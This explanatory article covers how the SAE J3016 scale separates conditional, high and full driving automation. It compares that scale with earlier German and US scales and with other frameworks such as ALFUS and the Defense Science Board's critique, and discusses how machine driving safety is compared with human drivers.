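# High and full automation: how the top levels are divided and what matching a human operator requires

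## What automation levels describe

Automation levels are numbered steps on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a job. At the lowest level, the person does everything. High automation, near the top, means that the machine runs without human help in limited conditions. Full automation means that it runs wherever a human operator could. The distinction matters for cars, trains, ships, aircraft and weapons, but it is easiest to learn from the terms used for driving.

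The best-known scale for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE, an association of engineers and technical experts, first issued the scale in 2014 and later revised it with the International Organization for Standardization. The scale is voluntary, but *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) calls it a de facto standard that more and more legal frameworks adopt.

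### One trip to work

Suppose a nurse drives to a hospital every morning. The trip starts on an unlit country lane, continues for twenty miles on a motorway, and ends in city streets and a multi-storey car park. Before starting the engine, she has decided to go, to leave at six and to take the motorway. SAE International calls such decisions strategic and leaves them out of the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task"). The driving task is everything she then does in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, deciding when to overtake, and signalling to other people. An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that can do the whole driving task for as long as it is switched on.

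The fallback is the response when a radar sensor fails on the motorway, for example, or when the car is about to leave the conditions its system can handle. It is a separate ability from driving. A system might drive well for hours but have no reliable way of coping with a failed sensor, in which case it has to call on a person, who may continue driving by hand. If the trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The car might pull onto the shoulder and turn on its hazard lights, or it may have to stop in its lane if there is no shoulder. A car stopped on a motorway is hardly safe, and Fernández Llorca lists the question of what counts as an acceptable minimum among the scale's well-known problems.

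The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for. It can include types of road, places, speeds, weather, times of day, and details such as visible lane markings. These conditions must all hold at once. If the nurse's car has a feature for motorways in fair weather, the country lane is outside its ODD, and so is the motorway in a snowstorm. Small lapses need not count. The system can follow a digital map or the car in front over a short stretch of worn lane markings, but a long stretch will trigger the fallback. The limits generally reflect what the technology can do, though SAE International adds that a company may also set them for business reasons such as revenue or risk management.

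SAE's six levels follow from who drives, who handles the fallback, and whether an ODD limits the system. On the nurse's trip they look like this:

- Level 0, no driving automation: she does all the driving, even if the car has emergency brakes that step in for a moment.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the car either steers or manages its speed, and she does the rest.
- Level 2, partial driving automation: the car steers and manages its speed, while she watches the road and corrects its mistakes.
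- Level 3, conditional driving automation: an ADS does all the driving within its ODD, perhaps a motorway traffic jam, and she can stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks or when something on the car plainly breaks.
- Level 4, high driving automation: an ADS does all the driving within its ODD and handles the fallback too, so she could sleep on the motorway, and if she slept past her exit the car would bring itself to a safe stop.
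- Level 5, full driving automation: an ADS does all of this with no ODD limit, and takes her from door to door wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

These names come from the 2021 edition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current revision, keeps the level numbers but lists each level under a short description, such as "human driving not needed to mitigate risk" for Level 4.

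An automation level applies to whichever feature is switched on. Fernández Llorca describes applying it to the whole car as a common misconception. The nurse's car could offer Level 1 cruise control on the lane, a Level 3 feature for motorway jams and Level 4 parking at the hospital, and she would use all three before seven o'clock.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by why a person must drive when prompted. At Level 3 the person must drive to keep the trip safe, so failing to respond is dangerous, whereas at Level 4 the person must drive only to reach the destination, so failing to respond makes them late.

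### Roles, conditions and performance

"The car drives itself" can be a claim about roles (nobody needs to take over), conditions (the system works everywhere a person could drive) or performance (the system drives as safely as a person). Advertisements, news reports and laws often conflate these claims, and much of the confusion about the top levels comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

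SAE International treats the person's role and the driving conditions as independent, but its scale combines them into a single row of numbers for simplicity. From Level 0 to Level 4, the number rises as the person's role shrinks. Level 5 keeps the same role as Level 4 but removes the limits on conditions. "Level 4" alone therefore gives almost no idea of where a vehicle can go, and an accurate description needs both the level and the operational design domain (ODD).

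A level describes what the maker intends the person and the system each to do, whatever they do in practice. The scale leaves out performance by design. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still the person who is supposed to take over. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe merely because it does not meet the definition of Level 4. The 2026 edition states explicitly that it is not a safety standard.

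Safety requirements come from other documents. One is China's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which TechNode covered in *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Another is the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

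Saying that a system performs the driving task implies some competence, since a system that hit one in ten parked cars would not be driving in any ordinary sense. But the definitions don't specify how much competence is required. A car that could go anywhere a person can, with nobody ready to take over, could still fit the description of Level 5 even if it crashed twice as often as people do.

A vehicle can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. One existing example is the driverless shuttle that circles a university campus on a fixed route at little more than walking pace. It fully satisfies the role claim, since its passengers don't have to do anything if a sensor fails. It falls far short of the condition claim because it cannot leave its loop. Its performance may well be excellent, but a clean safety record would prove little, since a person driving a minibus round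 the same loop at the same speed would probably hurt nobody either.

A city robotaxi is also Level 4, although driving among lorries, cyclists and pedestrians over many square miles is far harder than the shuttle's job. SAE International makes a similar point with the driverless people movers that airports have run on enclosed tracks for decades. They are Level 4, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather needs much more capable technology. The robotaxi still fails the condition claim, since it could not fetch the nurse from her village if the village lay outside its service area. Judging whether it satisfies the performance claim requires crash data, and the answer would hold only for the streets and weather in which the company collected the data.

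At Level 4, nobody needs to take over the driving, but many people may still help the vehicles remotely. For example, if a robotaxi stops in front of an object in its lane, a worker in a distant office might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the vehicle to go on. SAE's definitions allow this at Level 4 because the worker only gives advice while the ADS continues to steer, brake and watch the road. If the worker had to perform the fallback by driving the car remotely, even occasionally, the feature would be Level 3.

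A system can also do well on safety without replacing the human driver. A Level 2 feature supervised by an alert driver might crash less often than the same driver alone, but that result depends partly on the driver. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Koopman argues that the safety of such features depends on whether the human supervisor can intervene effectively when needed, and that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between Level 2 and Level 4. Drivers who overestimate what their car can do may stop paying attention, which removes the supervision that made the feature safe.

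Some lawmakers and their advisers deliberately define self-driving by how well a vehicle drives as well as by what the system does. The vocabulary of BSI (2023), Britain's national standards body, defines it as an ADS performing the full driving task within its ODD. According to a note there, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland extended this definition in 2022 to require that the vehicle drive "safely and legally" even if nobody is monitoring it. This is a reasonable legal requirement, but it means a vehicle could be Level 4 under SAE's definition and fail to count as self-driving under the Law Commissions' only because it drives badly.

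### Two ways to compare a machine with a person

Whether a machine is found to be as safe as a person can depend on the method used to compare them.

A case-by-case comparison starts from a single crash. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist who came out from behind a parked van. An investigator reconstructs the speeds and distances, assumes a human reaction time, and works out whether a human driver would have stopped. The answer depends heavily on which driver the investigator assumes. The "competent and careful" driver of the UN rules is a stricter standard than an average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

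An aggregate comparison sets the machine's crashes per million miles against the human rate and leaves out the details of each crash.

A robotaxi fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have crashes that they would have avoided. Suppose, using invented figures, that people driving 100 million miles in a city have 300 injury crashes, and a fleet covering the same distance on the same streets has 100. People would also have had 80 of those 100 crashes. The other 20 happen in situations that any ordinary driver handles without trouble, such as a lorry standing across the lane in full daylight. The fleet has then avoided 220 crashes and added 20. It is three times as safe as people in aggregate, but has failed to match a human driver in 20 cases.

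Both results are correct. A city deciding whether to admit the fleet has good reason to care about the 200 fewer crashes, while the injured people and their lawyers will care about the 20. The disagreement is partly about fairness, since the people the fleet injures may not be the people it saves, and more data would not settle that.

An aggregate comparison is misleading when the system and the human drivers travel in different conditions. Motorway miles in sunshine produce fewer crashes than city miles in rain, so a system that drives only the easy miles can beat the human average without driving any better than a human. The result of a case-by-case comparison depends on how long before the crash the investigator begins the analysis. Perhaps nobody could have stopped in time two seconds before the impact, but a person might have slowed down on seeing a parked van ten seconds before it and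 never have come so close.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the campus shuttle, a developer might argue that the vehicle stops for anything in its path and never goes fast enough to injure anyone seriously. The developer would support each claim with test results.

When a developer, a regulator or an army announces that a machine has reached high or full automation, readers need to know where the line between the two levels was drawn, which human the machine was compared with and in what conditions, and what would count as proof.

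## How SAE separated high from full automation

The line between Level 4 and Level 5 dates from January 2014, when SAE International issued the first edition of J3016. Two earlier scales, one German and one American, had a single top level instead of two. In both, that level had "full" in its name and would have included vehicles that now count as Level 4.

### One top level in Germany and the United States

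A project group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) developed the German scale to help work out how a driver's duties and a manufacturer's liability would change under German law as cars took over more of the driving. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, is the English translation of BASt's *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (2012). It sorts cars by the tasks left to the driver. Its five categories, in a table dated September 2010, are driver only, assisted driving, partial automation, high automation and full automation.

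Under high automation in this German sense, drivers can stop watching the road but have to take over when prompted, because the system cannot reach a minimal risk condition from every situation. The example is a "motorway chauffeur". Under full automation, the system can reach that condition from every situation. The example is a "motorway pilot", which works on motorways up to a certain speed and brakes to a standstill if the driver ignores the prompt. It counts as full automation even though it would not work on a country lane, because the definition covers only driving "within the specification of the application".

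SAE would put the chauffeur at Level 3 and the pilot at Level 4. German high automation thus became SAE's conditional automation, and German full automation became SAE's high automation. Anyone who applies SAE's names to a German paper from those years will place its highly and fully automated systems one level too high.

The group probably had little use for a higher category, because once a car can stay safe without a response from its driver, the driver's duties are the same whether the car works on one motorway or on every road in Europe. Such a car also seemed far away. Gasser and colleagues wrote that full automation fit for public traffic was not in view, and cited a presentation's estimate that it would arrive no earlier than 2050. A research car called Leonie was already driving itself round the Braunschweig ring road, but with a person on board who could step in at any moment.

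The American scale came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, issued in May 2013, has five levels numbered 0 to 4. At Level 4, "full self-driving automation", the vehicle does all the safety-critical driving and watches the road for an entire trip, with or without anyone on board. A person enters the destination but does not have to be available to drive at any point.

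This definition does not specify which trips the vehicle can make, in what weather or on which roads. Elsewhere in the statement, NHTSA said it was too soon to judge whether anyone could build a vehicle that drives itself safely "in all driving environments and traffic scenarios", and it did not give such a vehicle its own level.

The top levels of the two scales also differed. The German one covered cars that didn't need a driver as a backup, while the American one covered only cars that didn't need a driver for any part of the trip. A motorway pilot that can always park itself was at the top of the German scale, but it would apparently have been Level 3 in the United States because somebody has to drive the car to and from the motorway.

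### The sixth level

SAE International's task force says it reviewed the German BASt report, discussed it with the institute and largely adopted its levels. It then added a sixth level at the top, renamed the others to accommodate it, and wrote formal definitions for terms such as the driving task. OICA, the international association of carmakers, later added a sixth level too.

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary sheet for the new standard, defines a Level 5 system as one that does all the driving, full time, in "all roadway and environmental conditions that can be managed by a human driver". Its table lists Level 4 as covering "some driving modes" and Level 5 as covering "all driving modes". A driving mode was a type of scenario, such as merging onto an expressway, crawling through a traffic jam or driving round a closed campus. A car might handle every such scenario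 in clear weather but none of them in fog. SAE later replaced the term with the operational design domain (ODD) because it considered "driving mode" imprecise and thought it left out many of the conditions that matter.

The 2021 edition defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional" performance of the driving task and the fallback. The comparison with a human driver has moved from the definition to a note. According to the note, "unconditional" means that the system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any road conditions that a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably handle in a conventional vehicle.

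This requirement is narrower than the one from 2014. Read literally, the 2014 phrase "a human driver" could include a rally champion who can control a car on sheet ice. The driver in the 2021 note has ordinary skill and drives only when it is reasonable to do so.

SAE keeps Level 5 separate from Level 4 because only a Level 5 vehicle would do for people who cannot drive everything an ordinary car does for people who can. A low-speed city-centre shuttle can take a blind passenger across the centre, but not to a cousin's farm. SAE therefore considers it incorrect to call the shuttle "fully automated", and describes Level 5 as the mirror image of Level 0, where a person does all the driving and no ODD applies.

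NHTSA took more than two years to adopt SAE's levels. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016), from January, still equated "fully autonomous" with Level 4 of the agency's own scale. The U.S. Department of Transportation made the switch that September in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). Beveridge & Diamond's *DOT Releases Policy for Driverless Vehicle Testing and Deployment on US Roads*, a law firm's summary, describes the result as a single federal definition. In January, "Level 4" in American policy meant a vehicle that needs no driver for a whole trip, but by October it meant a system that handles its own fallback within stated limits.

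SAE International published a second edition of J3016 on 30 September 2016, a third in June 2018 and a fourth on 30 April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main purpose of the fourth edition, a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), was to clarify the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and to define remote support. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) see a shift from the first edition, which gave engineers a common vocabulary, to later ones that paid more attention to people, including those who run fleets and assist vehicles from a distance.

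SAE's current text is the 2026 revision, but ISO's catalogue still lists the 2021 text as its published edition and marks it for revision. SAE and ISO began work on a joint successor in August 2023.

### The two questions at the top of the scale

SAE assigns a level to a feature through a series of questions. The first are whether the feature steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, and whether it also watches for objects and events and responds to them. A feature that does all of this is at least Level 3. Two more questions separate Levels 3, 4 and 5.

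One distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 is who performs the fallback. If the feature ever relies on a person to do it, even in a few situations within its ODD, it is Level 3. Some Level 3 features can park themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside the road but need the driver when there is none. SAE International states that this does not make them Level 4, because a Level 4 feature has to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed. This is easier for slow vehicles because, as Gasser and colleagues pointed out, they are already close to a standstill, which is usually a fairly safe state.

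Levels 3 and 4 also differ in how soon a person can take over the driving. A Level 3 feature must hand over as soon as the person asks, since the person may have noticed a broken suspension part that the system has missed. A Level 4 feature can delay the handover if, for example, the vehicle is halfway round a tight bend or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to keep safely.

Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 guarantees a safe stop after every possible failure. If the main power and the backup power both fail, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot perform any fallback. The vehicle may have a separate mechanism that then stops it wherever it is. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as part of the levels.

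The other question, whether the feature has an ODD limit, separates Level 4 from Level 5. Any limit the maker designed in, whether on roads, places, speeds, weather or hours, makes the feature Level 4. The size of the ODD makes no difference, so a car that can drive on every road in France except when it snows is Level 4, like the campus shuttle.

### What "everywhere" leaves out

SAE International concedes that Level 5 might be impossible to achieve if "anywhere" were taken literally, so its standard qualifies the word in several ways. The levels apply only on roads open to the public, including car parks and campuses that the public can enter, so a Level 5 car does not have to cross a ploughed field. It also has to cover only its own region of the world, so a car designed for American roads can be Level 5 without handling traffic in Mumbai. The standard does not define how large a region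 is.

A Level 5 vehicle can also have legal or business limits on where it drives, as long as its technology does not cause them. SAE's example is a vehicle that can drive on all roads in the United States but cannot cross into Canada or Mexico, because the law there forbids it or the company sees no profit in it.

A fully automated system does not have to drive in conditions that a human driver could not manage either, such as a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice. It must still perform the fallback, for instance by pulling over and waiting for the weather to clear.

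The business exception is hard to reconcile with the rule that a feature with a limited ODD is Level 4, because a company may limit an ODD for business reasons too. Suppose a taxi company operates only in Phoenix and says its cars could drive anywhere in the country, but that it would lose money in other cities. The cars are Level 5 by the reasoning about the Canadian border but Level 4 by the ordinary rule about ODDs. The sensible reading is probably that the level depends on what the system could do if the company lifted the restriction, but nobody outside the company could check this while the cars stay in Phoenix.

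One of SAE's examples adds a further restriction by describing a Level 5 vehicle that can use "all mapped roads in the US that are navigable by a human driver". People can also drive on unmapped roads, such as those in a new housing estate, so this vehicle covers slightly less than the definition requires. The document does not explain the difference.

### Four invented vehicles

The first vehicle is a family car that drives itself on motorways. If a sensor fails, the car pulls onto the shoulder, but on long bridges, where there is no shoulder, the driver has to take over. That makes the car Level 3, even if such bridges are rare.

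The second is a lorry that drives itself between motorway junctions and can always bring itself to a safe stop. A driver takes it from the depot to the motorway and then sleeps in the cab. The motorway feature never relies on the driver for the fallback, but it works only on motorways, so it is Level 4.

The third is a taxi with no pedals that serves a whole city, day and night, in any weather that local drivers can handle. It is Level 4 because its software depends on detailed maps that stop at the city boundary, which is a technological limit.

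The fourth is a car that drives on every public road in Australia whenever an ordinary driver could reasonably do so. It waits out floods, and its maker has disabled it in New Zealand, where we assume the law does not yet permit it. It is Level 5 because neither restriction counts against it.

The three scales would sort these vehicles differently:

| Vehicle | German scale | US scale of 2013 | SAE scale of 2021 |
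|---|---|---|---|
| Car that needs its driver on bridges | High automation | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Motorway lorry | Full automation | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| City taxi | Full automation | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Car for all of Australia | Full automation | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Some of these placements don't fit the definitions exactly. For example, the German definition of full automation assumes a driver whom the car can prompt, and the taxi has none. Even so, of the three scales, only SAE's separates the taxi from the Australian car.

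### Why the maker assigns the level

Suppose a fault makes the Australian car stop on unsealed roads after heavy rain, while local drivers carry on. It is still Level 5 if its maker designed it for those roads. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a feature designed as Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. But if the maker had excluded unsealed roads after rain in the specification, the car would be Level 4, even though it would behave the same on the road and only the maker's intention would differ.

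Under SAE's rules, the maker assigns a feature's level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing, rather than measuring the level from performance. The level defines what users have to do. A good argument for this rule is that if the level depended on performance, every software fault could change who was responsible for the fallback, possibly in the middle of a journey. The rule also means that a prototype intended to be Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, so its maker cannot correctly call it Level 2 during testing.

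SAE International claims that no set of tests could settle a feature's level, though it does not argue for this at length. A Level 4 label implies that nobody will ever have to rescue the system within its ODD. One failure would be evidence against that, but no number of successful runs could prove it. At Level 5 the tester would also have to cover an open-ended range of roads and weather. Even a tester who knew exactly how the car behaves would not know what its maker intended. A car that pulls over in a downpour may have reached a limit that its maker set, or it may have failed at something it was designed to do.

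One objection is that makers then judge their own products. SAE's wording leaves some room for challenge, since a deficiency does not "automatically" change the level, but it sets no threshold at which failures would change it. The American policy of 2016 added a modest check. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that manufacturers were to classify their own systems, and that NHTSA would review the choice and tell them if it disagreed. Without a decisive test, the agency would presumably have to base its disagreement on design documents, the owner's manual and any pattern of failures.

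SAE also rules out fractional levels and does not allow one feature to be both Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 feature that can park itself in most foreseeable conditions is still Level 3, and calling it "partial Level 4" or "Level 3.8" would violate the definitions. SAE argues that fractional levels would blur the division of roles between the person and the system. This argument is convincing for the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, because a driver needs to know whether it is all right to fall asleep.

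The argument against fractional levels is less convincing between Levels 4 and 5. Nobody has to take over at either level, so a fraction would not confuse anyone about their role, and the range of conditions a vehicle can handle varies by degree. A taxi that can drive itself on 98 per cent of a country's roads has far more in common with a Level 5 car than with a campus shuttle, but the taxi and the shuttle are both Level 4. Several writers have proposed finer divisions for this reason.

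SAE International also intends the level numbers to be names rather than ranks. It says they imply nothing about merit, technical sophistication or the order in which features will reach the market. Readers may still rank the levels because the scale runs from 0 to 5, and SAE's document may encourage this by listing "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the changes SAE made to the German scale.

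### What a Level 5 label proves about driving

The SAE levels don't measure how well a car drives, so a Level 5 car could in principle drive badly. Suppose the Australian car has three times as many crashes per mile as local drivers on the same roads. Two parts of the definition might seem to disqualify it from Level 5.

SAE's note on full automation uses the "typically skilled human driver" only to define which roads and conditions the system has to handle. The car must be able to go wherever such a driver could reasonably go, but the note does not require it to drive as safely as that driver.

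The other, stronger objection rests on the requirement to detect and respond to objects and events. SAE International describes Level 1 and Level 2 features as capable of only limited detection and response, so there are some events they cannot recognise or handle. From Level 3 upwards, the system is supposed to do this part of the task completely. If the Australian car regularly failed to notice kangaroos, a critic could fairly say that it was not performing the whole driving task. The objection would rule out a hopeless system, but SAE sets no maximum rate of misses. A maker who had designed the car to avoid kangaroos could call the misses a performance deficiency in a Level 5 feature, and the car would keep its Level 5 label under the rule about design intent.

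A buyer can learn from the "full automation" label that the maker designed the car to go wherever an ordinary driver could, and that nobody on board has to be ready to drive. The buyer needs other evidence to know whether the car drives well, or even whether it can actually go everywhere it was designed to go.

### "Reasonably" and "typically skilled"

The 2021 edition defines more than thirty terms, but not "reasonably" or "typically skilled". Typical skill varies from place to place. A driver in northern Sweden may drive without concern on a snow-covered road that would keep most Sicilians at home. Tying Level 5 to a region of the world helps a little, but Sweden and Sicily may well belong to the same region. It is also unclear whether the typical driver is the median licence holder, and whether the "conventional vehicle" has winter tyres. The definition also leaves speed unspecified, so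 a car that creeps through fog at walking pace, while people around it drive at 30 miles an hour, is arguably still operating in fog.

"Reasonably" is even harder to interpret. It could refer to what the law permits, what a prudent person would risk, or what people commonly do. These standards differ when water covers the road. Many drivers go through shallow floodwater, but a few get stuck, and some drown in water that looked shallow. SAE lists flooded roads among the conditions a driver could not manage, but doesn't specify a depth.

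The vagueness tends to favour the maker, who can say wherever the car stops that no reasonable driver would have continued. A critic can reply only by finding drivers who did. The dispute matters because a Level 5 car differs from a Level 4 car with a very large ODD in how it handles bad conditions. A car that drives in all other conditions but is designed to stop in heavy snow is Level 4 if a typical driver could reasonably have continued, and Level 5 if not.

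A regulator could settle such cases by publishing limits for each region, such as a maximum water depth or a minimum visibility, so that makers would know what Level 5 requires. But a list of the conditions in which a vehicle has to work is very close to an ODD, which a Level 5 vehicle is not supposed to have.

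## Proposals to divide the top levels more finely

Level 4 covers both an airport people mover and a robotaxi in dense city traffic. In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) note that Level 4 vehicles may also differ in whether they can drive at night. They add that a one-off research car may cover a whole city, but only under safety arrangements that its developers could not extend to other cases.

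Betz and colleagues describe a proposal by Chen and co-workers to divide Level 4 into five sub-levels based on the road: 4-A for dedicated guideways, 4-B for expressways, 4-C for well-structured roads, 4-D for roads with limited structure and 4-E for disorganised areas. The people mover would be 4-A, and the robotaxi probably 4-C or 4-D. The scheme is easy to understand, but it covers only the type of road. A car that can drive on expressways on snowy nights and one that can do so only on dry afternoons would both be 4-B. Most other proposals therefore grade several factors separately.

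### Ten steps towards a pilot

Military engineers had the same difficulty with drones. In 2002 Bruce Clough and others at the US Air Force Research Laboratory set out the Autonomous Control Levels, a ten-step scale for unmanned aircraft. *The Autonomy Question*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes their reasoning that because engineers were writing software to take over a pilot's decisions, they could measure a drone against the pilot functions it replaced. The top step is therefore a drone with human-like abilities.

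Unlike SAE's levels, this scale grades competence. A drone at the top level makes decisions as well as a pilot but might be unable to fly in icy cloud. NASA staff planning long science flights at high altitude found the ten-step scale too extensive and too nuanced for their aircraft.

### Three scores instead of one

Clough also contributed to a broader framework called ALFUS, which NIST, the American government's measurement institute, coordinated from 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the results of 17 workshops. The working group first called its central idea "autonomy levels" but renamed it "contextual autonomous capability", because a system's independence from people means little unless the task is known. The group's example is a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but is not highly autonomous.

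ALFUS has three axes, each with reference levels from 0 to 10:

- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks, the amount of planning on the way, and the need to cooperate with other vehicles.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and enemy action.
- Human independence covers the share of the mission during which people intervene, the share of the plan they prepared, and whether they give the vehicle a whole mission or control its every movement.

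One proposed measure of the environment is the "solution ratio", the number of moves open to a robot divided by the number that would be correct. On a flat, empty field every move is correct, so the ratio is 1. If only one of eight directions is safe, the ratio is 8, and if none is safe, it is infinite. Huang and colleagues point out that a railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, since the only way forward is the right one, even though the tunnel is much harder. They therefore add a difficulty rating that covers factors such as how little clearance a bridge leaves on either side of the vehicle.

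The group had also not yet decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed amount. In a worked example, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, and the combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. This formula divides by the number of metrics, so with these weights two scores of 10 would combine to 11, above the scale's maximum of 10. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in an ordinary weighted average, would give the subtask about 7.1.

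More seriously, averages hide weaknesses. A vehicle with clever tactics and poor perception cannot carry out a complex mission, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of those two scores. They also doubt that a single number for all three axes would be useful, because scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same total as 2, 5 and 8 but describe very different machines.

The axes also overlap. An early NIST outline puts independence from the operator's radio link under environmental difficulty, although it seems to belong under human independence.

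The reference table requires both "human level performance" and "omniscient" awareness of the situation for the top score on the mission axis. No human is omniscient, so a machine could match a skilled soldier in every respect and still miss that score.

### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, and the task force that wrote the report had reviewed many of the studies of levels that the department had paid for.

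Its main objection was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and people and computers can divide the work differently for each one. A drone might hold its course unaided while a person decides where to point its camera, and then land itself later. The drone is operating at several levels at once, so no single level describes the whole flight.

The task force also thought that levels had distorted engineering. It traced most of the military scales to popularised versions of early work by Thomas Sheridan, whose vocabulary described who was doing what at a given moment. The armed services had turned this vocabulary into a ranking and paid for machines that would reach the next level. According to the task force, the resulting designs were brittle, working in expected situations but needing extra staff in others. It added that talk of full autonomy encouraged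 fears of uncontrolled machines, when in its view "there are no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

The objection about simultaneous functions is strong. The evidence that levels caused bad designs is weaker, because the task force did not compare programmes that used levels with those that didn't. The task force reports that a single combat air patrol by drones could need 170 people, but attributes this to commanders demanding far more patrols than the designers had planned for.

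The Defense Science Board proposed examining each design from three angles instead of using levels. Designers would ask whom a function helps, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes between launch and landing. They would also examine five trade-offs, such as the one between doing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises. These are good questions for designers, but the answers don't produce a grade, and a car's owner could not use them to tell whether it is safe to sleep while the car drives.

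The advice applies less well to cars because an SAE level describes a single feature rather than a whole trip, so using one number leaves out less information.

The military also continued to use levels of automation. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of its chief scientist, let the level vary by function, with control passing back and forth between person and machine. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022) proposed a new framework for unmanned aircraft. In *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, Penney called SAE's standard a good starting point.

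### Adding conditions and readiness to an SAE level

Betz and colleagues keep the SAE level, which they call the "level of responsibility", and add a short code for the operational design domain (ODD) and a readiness score. The code covers the country, other road users, road type, weather and light, speed, and any special requirements. The readiness score runs from 1 to 9 and is adapted from a NASA scale. A system at 6 has driven in a real vehicle with a safety driver. At 7, its developers have validated it in its intended conditions, still with a safety driver. At 8 it has approval, and at 9 it is in commercial use without a safety driver.

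They coded Waymo's San Francisco robotaxis, as of 2024, as Level 4 with a readiness of 9. The code covers mixed traffic on highways and city streets in San Francisco only, by day and night, in dry or wet weather without frost, at speeds below 60 km/h. A valet parking system in a garage closed to people is also Level 4, but its code shows that it is less capable, since it covers only automated traffic and speeds below 7 km/h.

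While writing the codes, Betz and colleagues also concluded that a Level 4 system restricted to the highway itself makes no sense, because the car has to be able to take a sleeping passenger to a parking place beside the highway. This is a stricter view of the fallback than SAE's, which accepts a stop on the shoulder.

The codes are still coarse, with the same letter for drizzle and a cloudburst, and they have no symbol for "whatever a person could manage". Betz and colleagues leave out Level 5 because they do not expect it for decades. They take it to mean driving everywhere under every condition, which is more than SAE requires.

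### Categories based on people's roles

In *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023) wanted a scheme to also suit mines, harbours and farms, where machines do more than drive. They distinguish nine ways a vehicle can work alone or with others. For example, a digger and the truck it is loading are "coordinated" if the truck signals that it is full, "choreographed" if the truck leaves once it reaches a certain weight, and "orchestrated" if a control system directs both.

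The scheme has only four categories for the human role: manual operation, assisted operation, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Levels 4 and 5 both fall under "unsupervised automation". The scheme's example of orchestration is a centrally directed taxi fleet, and an airport's people movers would presumably count as orchestrated too. The people mover and the robotaxi could therefore share one of the scheme's 36 possible combinations.

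The four roles resemble a proposal that Philip Koopman, the safety researcher, made in 2022. As Warg and colleagues summarise it, Koopman's categories are:

- Driver assistance: a licensed driver drives, with help from the car.
- Supervised automation: the car keeps its lane and speed, and a licensed driver watches the road and deals with everything else.
- Autonomous operation: there is no human driver, and the vehicle is responsible for driving and safety.
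- Vehicle testing: a trained safety driver guards against dangerous behaviour that the testers expect to see.

Responsibility in Koopman's third category presumably falls on the maker or operator, since a car cannot pay damages. None of the categories fits the user of a Level 3 feature. Koopman puts a robotaxi prototype with a safety driver under vehicle testing, while SAE already counts it as Level 4. Koopman's label would probably be more useful to a cyclist beside it.

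Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, divides the upper levels by whether a driver is present. Its "eyes-off" car can stop itself safely but needs a person on board for problems that are not urgent, such as getting moving again after stopping for a police officer's hand signal. A "no driver" vehicle has only remote help for such problems. Both could be Level 4 under SAE's definitions, although only the "no driver" vehicle can travel empty.

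### Approval by use case in the European Union

European regulators classify driverless vehicles by use case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers three: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them "hub-to-hub" along a predefined route with fixed start and end points, and automated valet parking. The regulation calls all these vehicles "fully automated", but each is limited to an ODD, so they are Level 4 in SAE's terms.

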